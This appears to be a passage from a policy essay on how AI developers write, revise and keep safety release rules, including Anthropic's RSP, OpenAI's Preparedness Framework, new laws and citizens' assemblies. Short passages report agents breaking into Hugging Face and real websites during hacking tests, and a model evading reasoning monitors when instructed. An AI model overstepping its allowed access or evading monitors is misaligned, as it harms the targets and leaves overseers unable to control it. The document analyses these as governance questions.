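The critics object that if a company can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it becomes burdensome, others have little reason to rely on it. Under the current RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Karnofsky replies that the rewrite took him about a year of hard work, which is not what people imagine when they hear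 that a company can revise its policy at any time. But all of that resistance came from within the company, not from the public.

Karnofsky also argues that strict promises do little good, because a company that cares about safety distorts its plans to satisfy them, and one that doesn't will drop them when they start to hurt it. This overlooks companies whose staff disagree about safety, where a written promise helps those arguing for caution. Karnofsky relies on the same effect when he explains why the work on jailbreaks succeeded.

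Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it but used its escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, because relying on the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use and explain why the company decided to proceed.

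Williams and Freund approve with reservations. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and admitting high risk in a published report probably won't. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may copy the retreat without adding the reports. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level of ability.

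They add that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if the problem is really one of collective action. One of Karnofsky's critics made a similar point. This critic had expected the company to weaken its commitments, but was surprised that Karnofsky seemed to shirk responsibility for getting governments to act.

### Escape clauses and conditional promises

The old promise always had an exception. METR's 2023 proposal let a developer continue past its limits if competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had tried everything else, including campaigning intensively for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

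Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic put this broader exception in a footnote, which helps explain why so many readers thought the promise was firm.

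OpenAI's clause has more conditions. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition sets a minimum, but a very low one if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

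Karnofsky rejected the option of keeping Anthropic's old promise and using the clause when necessary. METR's proposal had assumed that a company would sound the alarm when it used such a clause. He expected that in the current political climate nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they could scrap commitments that became inconvenient.

In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic therefore promises strong safeguards only if its competitors have them too, or if it is far ahead. It used to promise them unless its competitors lagged behind. An appendix describes three situations, and in the first two, "highly capable" models are those that cross the threshold for automated research.

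| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
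| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

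The second promise may seldom take effect even if most developers are careful. Suppose there are four competitors, each with an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, and that Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence of them where they exist. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four competitors meet the condition is

(0.8 × 0.7)⁴ ≈ 0.10.

With perfect evidence, the probability that the promise applies would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Outside audits could therefore make the promise about four times as likely to apply, even if no company became more careful.

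If every developer made the same conditional promise, the result would depend on where they started. Once all of them had strong safeguards, each would be bound to keep up with the rest. But if all of them had weak safeguards, the condition for improving would never be met, so nobody would have to improve. For safeguards to get stronger, one developer would have to improve first, or a government would have to get them all to act together.

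### A security standard narrowed just before use

Anthropic had already weakened one of its rules shortly before having to meet it. Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. It had never covered theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded theft by sophisticated insiders in general and by any insider under a state's control.

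Anthropic explained that the standard was mainly a defence against novices who want to make weapons. Novices are more likely to get dangerous help in large numbers through a jailbreak that works on every question than through stolen weights. Few employees would be able to steal the weights, so Anthropic thought those employees hardly affected the risk.

This argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to trust. According to Karnofsky, people had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protecting the weights from skilled engineers with authorised access to them, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. If it did not require this, he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it even without limiting how fast data can leave its systems, one of its most prominent security measures. The change therefore settled the disagreement in favour of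 the reading that was easy to meet. An independent reviewer might have approved the change, but Anthropic did not need outside approval.

### What OpenAI did at the Critical level

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply the strictest rule it had on paper. Under its April 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

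Critics doubted the framework from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, objected that even the standard for High, the lower level, did not make clear how much assurance would be enough. Another critic, quoted in Fortune (2025), accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad overall that it had updated the document.

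OpenAI's first pause in 2026 came before the rule applied. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems. After its 7 August announcement about Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI continued the internal work on Astra that already met its new security requirements and paused the rest.

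On 18 August, many of these activities were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI never announced a complete halt, and it is debatable whether it broke its rule. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and until 1 September OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. By then it had new controls in place and could say that it had specified what the Critical level required. But the framework calls for "extreme caution" even with models that OpenAI only expects to reach that level. OpenAI also described the new controls in announcements about Astra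 before it had finished revising the framework, so it was deciding what the Critical standard should be while preparing to release the first model that had to meet it.

The new safeguards did have drawbacks for OpenAI. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Staff are now expected to stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. At first, OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

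Nothing in the framework specifies whether 91.5 percent is enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

OpenAI has other layers of defence, including classifiers and monitors that check the model's reasoning. But its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still judged that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, as the framework requires, and outsiders had no agreed standard for checking that judgment.

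It is also hard to say how much of the caution came from the rule. The break-in had embarrassed OpenAI and exposed weaknesses in its security, so the company would probably have slowed down anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI, traditionally less cautious than Anthropic, was now the one holding back a model, while Anthropic maintained that its commitment to safety hadn't changed.

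A rule also needs people inside the company who will insist on it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the Critical decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical too, and released it on 17 November. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models with their safeguards off and reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that they had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute thinks this result supports the rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, describes what had become the company's routine of isolating models during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely in internal use,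 and guarding against misuse after release.

In April 2025, OpenAI's rule for the Critical level was to halt development until it had specified better safeguards. By November 2026 it had released two Critical models within eleven weeks. That may be a good outcome if the safeguards work, but OpenAI alone decided when it had met the rule's condition.

### What the law adds

Laws on frontier AI now make some of these voluntary practices mandatory, but mostly leave the content of the rules to developers.

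| Law | What it requires | Who sets the thresholds and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Companies that sign must write a framework, assess four named types of risk, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Mostly the developer, which writes its own criteria for acceptable risk |

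The European code comes closest to specifying what a developer's rules must contain. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The four risks that signatories must assess include hacking and harmful manipulation, both of which Anthropic leaves out of its RSP. Signatories must also plan for threats from insiders, whom Anthropic largely excluded from its security standard in 2025.

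California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the month before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change. The law lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. It makes secretly breaking a rule riskier, since the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but does little to stop a company from publicly weakening the rule.

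Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of the Californian law and the European code. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) explained that its Preparedness Framework also contains internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to put only safe promises in the enforceable document. As a result, the promises that matter most in an emergency may have the least legal protection.

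### Intervention without a standing rule

The US government showed in June 2026 that an outsider can stop a developer quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models, and explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

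Unlike the companies' own rules, this kind of intervention comes from an authority that the developer can't overrule. But without a standing rule, developers can't prepare safeguards a year ahead for requirements they don't know, and citizens can't judge whether the government treated two companies alike. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials were still keeping the details secret in early November.

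Congress has considered more formal powers but has not yet enacted any. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

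Any of these would make it harder for a company to release a model by rewriting its own rule. They would also solve part of the collective-action problem, since the same regulator would cover Anthropic and its American competitors, though foreign developers would be harder to regulate.

### Would public deliberation make a rule harder to abandon?

No frontier developer has adopted a release rule written by a citizens' assembly, so there is no direct evidence of whether a developer would keep such a rule under pressure.

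According to Karnofsky, the RSP changed behaviour at Anthropic partly because staff knew that leaders had publicly declared a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. A rule that a thousand citizens had helped write on television, with their reasons on record, would probably be more embarrassing to drop. The citizens could also say what they had meant by it, which would make a convenient reinterpretation harder to defend.

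But experience elsewhere suggests that public involvement isn't enough. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's use of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. Their work drew attention to the broken promise but didn't make the government keep it. Countries also comply with budget rules only about 60 percent of the time, even though those rules often have the authority of an elected parliament.

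In a more encouraging case, an Irish convention made up mostly of citizens recommended legalising same-sex marriage, and voters put it in the constitution in 2015. Deliberation helped produce the rule, but the constitution protects it, because politicians can't undo it without another referendum. An equivalent protection for AI would be a law or contract that lets someone outside the company enforce the assembly's rule, or at least block changes to it.

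Deliberation could also make a rule easier to abandon if it produced demands that no company could meet. An assembly that told developers to protect their models against the best intelligence services within a year would recreate the pressure Karnofsky described, and staff would again have strong reasons to conclude that no model had crossed the threshold. Before the members vote, engineers should tell them which safeguards a company could build in a year and which would require it to stop. The members might still choose the stricter rule, but they would know they were voting for a pause and could say who should have the power to order it.

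## How can rules be revised without losing their public authority?

Citizens who help write a rule approve a particular text, but AI changes so quickly that the text will soon need revising. If the developer revises it alone, the rule may eventually have little in common with what the citizens approved. But if every change must go back to an assembly, the developer may spend most of a year applying a rule that everybody knows is wrong. The revision records of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this problem would arise within the first year.

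### How often the rules change

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years.

| Version | In force from | Days since previous version | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Rewrite: new thresholds and a new way of testing against them |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Edit: new threshold for state weapons programmes, separate levels for AI research |
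| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Edit: narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Rewrite: no general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Edit: new wording for the research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Edit: more powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Edit: new definition of the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Edit: research threshold again, and the scope of Risk Reports |

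Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its list.

The average gap between versions was 128 days, and five of the eight gaps lasted 44 days or less. Citizens' assemblies take 47 weeks (329 days) on average, and only the first gap was that long. An assembly that began work when version 3.0 took effect would report in January 2027, and Anthropic has already amended that text four times.

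The rewrites came more slowly. Version 2.0 came 392 days after the first version, and version 3.0 took effect 497 days after version 2.0. An assembly could roughly keep pace with rewrites, which suggests letting citizens decide the parts of a rule that only a rewrite would change. But a short edit can also matter a great deal, so whoever decides which changes are minor has real power over the rule. Anthropic described version 2.2 as a "minor revision" to a footnote, yet it removed whole groups of insiders from the security standard.

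OpenAI has changed its Model Spec about as often. The dates and descriptions from September 2025 to August 2026 come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The last entry comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements.

| Version | Days since previous version | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | First version |
| 12 February 2025 | About nine months | Second version |
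| 11 April 2025 | 58 | Revision |
| 12 September 2025 | 154 | Edit: principles for agents, a new top level of authority, some public input |
| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Edit: mental health and emotional reliance on AI |
| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Edit: principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | Edit: teenagers' relationships with AI, false premises in questions |
| 29 October 2026 | 72 | Reorganisation around five values |

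None of these gaps between versions was long enough to hold an average assembly. The September 2025 version included improvements from OpenAI's collective alignment study. About 13 months later, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around human intent, harm, honesty, human agency and care, and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. In its note on the reorganisation, OpenAI did not explain what happened to the public's contributions.

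Citizens can't object to a change they haven't heard about. OpenAI no longer writes a blog post for every update, though it keeps an archive of every version since February 2025. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for most edits, but its list from May 2026 had none for either rewrite, where readers needed the most help. The August Risk Report partly makes up for this with a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

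### Who may change them

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy gives the Trust no veto over these changes, so the Trust has less say over the policy than over the choice of outside reviewers, which requires its approval. The officer also interprets the policy, and if an interpretation is criticized, can propose new wording that supports it.

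OpenAI spreads the power over its Model Spec more widely among its staff, but neither company gives anyone outside it a vote.

A 2024 change to Anthropic's RSP shows why an outside vote might matter. The first version required tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. It reported that the extra time had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months in the next version. The company had a decent argument, since the short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. But Anthropic had missed the deadline and then decided for itself that the deadline was too short. An outside body might have agreed, which would have given the public more reason to believe the company's argument.

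### Separating the aims from the technical text

One remedy is to write the rule in two layers. Citizens set the upper layer, which contains the rule's aims and limits: which harms it should prevent, how much risk is acceptable, and which way to decide in doubtful cases. The lower layer contains the tests, passing scores and lists of safeguards. The developer may edit the lower layer quickly as long as the changes stay within those limits, but needs the citizens' approval to change the upper layer.

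The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission adjust the law's threshold for training computation. Specialists can therefore keep the number up to date without a new law. Either the Parliament or the governments can stop an adjustment by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

AI companies use layers too, but write all of them themselves. Anthropic keeps its safety goals in a separate roadmap, which it can edit without changing the RSP. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached its goal of matching its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed the goal from the roadmap on 19 October. The RSP stayed the same. OpenAI's Model Spec places a small set of hard rules above a larger set of defaults that users and developers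 can override. A preamble of general aims helps to settle ambiguities in the rest.

When rules have two layers, a change in the lower one can defeat the upper one. A developer could keep a promise never to release a model that gives novices real help with weapons, but switch to an easier test of whether a model does. Two provisions would limit this. An outside reviewer could send an edit to the lower layer to the citizens whenever it changed who was protected or how much risk they bore, and edits could apply only to models that had not yet entered testing. Under the second provision, Anthropic would have had to apply its older, broader security standard to Claude Opus 4, because it narrowed that standard only eight days before releasing the model.

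Both companies have moved towards general texts that need fewer changes. In 2024, Anthropic replaced many of its specific ASL-3 requirements with descriptions of the result the safeguards had to achieve. It now regards a fixed list of controls for future models as "overly rigid". A slow public process can keep up with a general text more easily, but such a text also leaves more decisions to the people who apply it.

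### When to reopen a rule

The simplest way to get a rule reviewed is to set a date for the review. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave the government temporary powers, most of which expired after two years, and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep them. Nobody had to prove that something had gone wrong before a vote. But members had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, and each time they voted to renew them.

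For AI, a fixed review date may come too late. If a fault can appear at any time of year, an annual review would come six months later on average. A 47-week assembly would then bring the delay to nearly 17 months. In that time, a developer that releases four major models a year would release five or six under the faulty rule.

A rule can instead come up for review when a particular event occurs. In version 2.1 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. This was a sensible trigger, because such a move meant the models had changed in an important way. Version 3.4 has no equivalent. Triggers of this kind depend on somebody declaring that the event has happened, and the developer usually knows first. Events that outsiders can see, such as a company withholding a model or reporting a serious accident, are therefore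 safer triggers than a private test result. A missed deadline should perhaps prompt an outside inquiry, but it shouldn't by itself let the developer loosen the rule.

Until the revision is ready, the rule also needs a default for cases its drafters did not foresee. Since 1997, European food law has required companies to get approval before selling any food that Europeans did not eat in significant amounts before 15 May of that year, so the drafters did not have to imagine every new food. The drawback is that harmless products wait along with risky ones. Even this default was unclear in places. People disagreed for years about whether the original regulation covered whole insects, until the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that it did not.

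Anthropic's own default, that it may pause where the RSP does not require it, allows caution without requiring any.

### Bringing the citizens back

Citizens can also approve a change after it takes effect. During the pandemic, British ministers could impose urgent public health rules at once, but the rules lapsed unless both houses of Parliament approved them within 28 days, not counting recesses. The Commons approved England's first lockdown in May 2020, nearly six weeks after it began. A developer could amend the upper layer in an emergency, and the change would lapse after, say, four months unless citizens confirmed it. Late approval works badly for changes that loosen a rule, because if a looser rule lets a developer release a model's weights, nobody can undo the release when citizens later reject the change. Only amendments that tighten a rule should take effect before citizens vote.

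Review after the fact can cover decisions as well as amendments. Anthropic already reviews its decisions to start using certain models internally. Each Risk Report must discuss the decisions made since the previous report and whether they still look reasonable given what the company has since learned. A citizens' panel could examine the same account and publish its own view, much as members of the French climate convention graded their government in 2021. Hindsight would be a problem, because a reckless release that happened to do no harm can look like a good decision. The organisers could reduce this problem by showing the panel the evidence available at the time and asking for its judgement before revealing what happened next.

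Revising rules through public deliberation requires citizens who are still available when a question comes up. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has about 80,000 inhabitants and has had a permanent Citizens' Council since 2019. Its 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have taken part in an assembly, serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. The council chooses subjects and calls a separate assembly to write recommendations on each. These assemblies have 25 to 50 members, also chosen by lot, and meet at least three times over about three months. The regional parliament has to discuss their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any.

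A council of this kind for AI could remember why a rule took its present form, demand a review, and call a panel without first spending months setting one up. Three of the eight gaps between versions of the RSP were long enough for a three-month panel, while only one was long enough for an average assembly. Even a three-month panel couldn't have kept up with the edits of spring 2026, so the council would also need the two layers.

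Ostbelgien's council depends on a parliament that set it up and agreed to respond to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parliament above them, and people in many countries use their models. Council members who deal with the same company experts for 18 months may come to see the issues as those experts do. Replacing members more often would reduce this risk but lose some of the knowledge that makes a permanent council useful.

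### A compulsory wait between models

Another approach is to slow the technology down to give the rules time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. Under this proposal, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

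Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself and may lengthen that period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). It also postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

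Anthropic's *Release notes* date the launch of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to 1 September 2026, and their successors followed on 9 November, 69 days later. If the wait had started at launch, a 14-day wait would have left 55 days in which the September models could help build the November ones, a 60-day wait would have left nine days, and a 90-day wait would have left none. However, companies use models internally before launch, so the effect of a wait depends heavily on when it begins.

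Under American law, companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days. The authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information. The waiting period starts only when the companies file. A waiting period for AI could likewise start when outside reviewers receive the test results, so that a developer who withheld evidence would only delay itself.

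Amodei's wait would not automatically give the public time to revise a release rule, because the developer could sell the model in the meantime. If the law also held back general release, 90 days would be just enough for a panel like Ostbelgien's, and 14 days would allow perhaps two weekend meetings of an existing council.

Someone would also need the power to extend the wait. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports Amodei's suggestion that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause in training is warranted. Until such a law exists, the company decides. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because it judged that its classifiers against misuse were inadequate, and it will also judge when they are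 good enough.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised this objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The 14-day wait is open to the same objection, because Anthropic chose a period far shorter than the one its chief executive recommends. But the wait does give legislators a trial to learn from.

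### An invented rule, tried on Mythos Preview

The rule below is invented, and its numbers have no technical basis. It shows how two layers, a default, and a reopening clause might fit together in a rule on releasing models with strong hacking skills. A permanent citizens' council controls clauses 1 to 5. The developer may edit clauses 6 and 7 if it publishes its reasons, but its edits apply only to models that have not yet entered testing.

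| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Aim | People who maintain important software should have time to repair it before attackers get a model that can break it. |
| 2. Bound | If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, the developer may not release it to the general public until an outside reviewer finds that its safeguards prevent ordinary users from doing this. |
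| 3. Limited access | The developer may give such a model to organisations that will use it to repair or defend software. It must first send its test results to the reviewer, and must inform the public within 45 days of giving access. |
| 4. Default | The developer may not release a model generally while its status under clause 2 is unclear, or after the developer or the reviewer reports a serious danger that clause 2 does not name. The reviewer decides unclear cases within 14 days. For an unnamed danger, the hold lasts until the council has acted under clause 5. |
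| 5. Reopening | When a developer first withholds a model under this rule, the council has 60 days to confirm or change clauses 1 to 5. The old text applies in the meantime. |
| 6. Capability test | Clause 2 applies to a model that produces working attacks on at least 3 of 20 listed programs. |
| 7. Safeguard test | Safeguards pass if no more than 1 in 100 attempts to obtain a working attack succeeds. |

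Suppose this rule had been in force when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had sent its results to the reviewer the same day. Testing would have taken longer, so the reviewer's date below is the earliest possible.

| Date in 2026 | Question | Who decides under the draft | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | May staff use the model? | Anthropic, because the draft covers only access from outside | Staff began using it |
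| By 10 March | Does clause 2 apply, if the test leaves doubt? | The reviewer | Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking |
| Before 7 April | Which outsiders get access? | Anthropic, after sending its results to the reviewer | Anthropic chose partners, many of which had access for several weeks before the announcement |
| 7 April | May the public use it? | The council, which settled this in advance in clause 2 | Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily |
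| By 6 June | Are the aims and bounds still right? | The council | No public body reviewed them |
| June | Are the safeguards on Fable 5 good enough for general release? | The reviewer | Anthropic decided that they were |

The draft would have changed little on 7 April. Mythos Preview had exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so clause 2 would almost certainly have barred its public release, but Anthropic withheld it from the public anyway. The announcement would also have met the deadline in clause 3, even if the first partner had received the model on 24 February.

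June would have been quite different, because the public would have known since April what Anthropic had to show before a general release, and the reviewer would have judged whether it had done so. The council could have finished its work just before Fable 5 came out. An average assembly that started on 7 April would still be meeting and would report in March 2027.

Writing a rule about hacking is easy after a model has caused alarm by hacking, so a fairer test is to remove hacking from clause 2 and see whether the default would still have applied to the model. It would have, but only if Anthropic or the reviewer had reported the danger. Anthropic did recognise it in April. A company more eager to release could have presented the same test results as evidence of a useful new tool for programmers, and the default would then have applied only if the reviewer had reported the danger.

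The draft also leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Anthropic would write the list of 20 programs and could choose ones that are unusually hard to attack. The safeguard test is also less strict than it sounds. At a success rate of 1 in 100, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one working attack.

The reviewer would have to decide whether safeguards that pass this test "prevent ordinary users" from attacking software, as clause 2 requires. If they don't, the bound should override the test, but the draft doesn't include this rule, so the council would have to add it within its 60 days.

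Anthropic would also still choose its partners. Large technology companies could repair their products first, while volunteers who maintain free software might wait, even though much of the internet relies on their work. Citizens could reasonably ask for places to be reserved for these volunteers. The draft also doesn't cover internal use, so it would not have prevented the incidents in which models broke into real websites during testing. And it doesn't specify who appoints and pays the reviewer, or who could stop Anthropic from withdrawing from the rule. A council can't settle those last points by amending a text that the company follows voluntarily.
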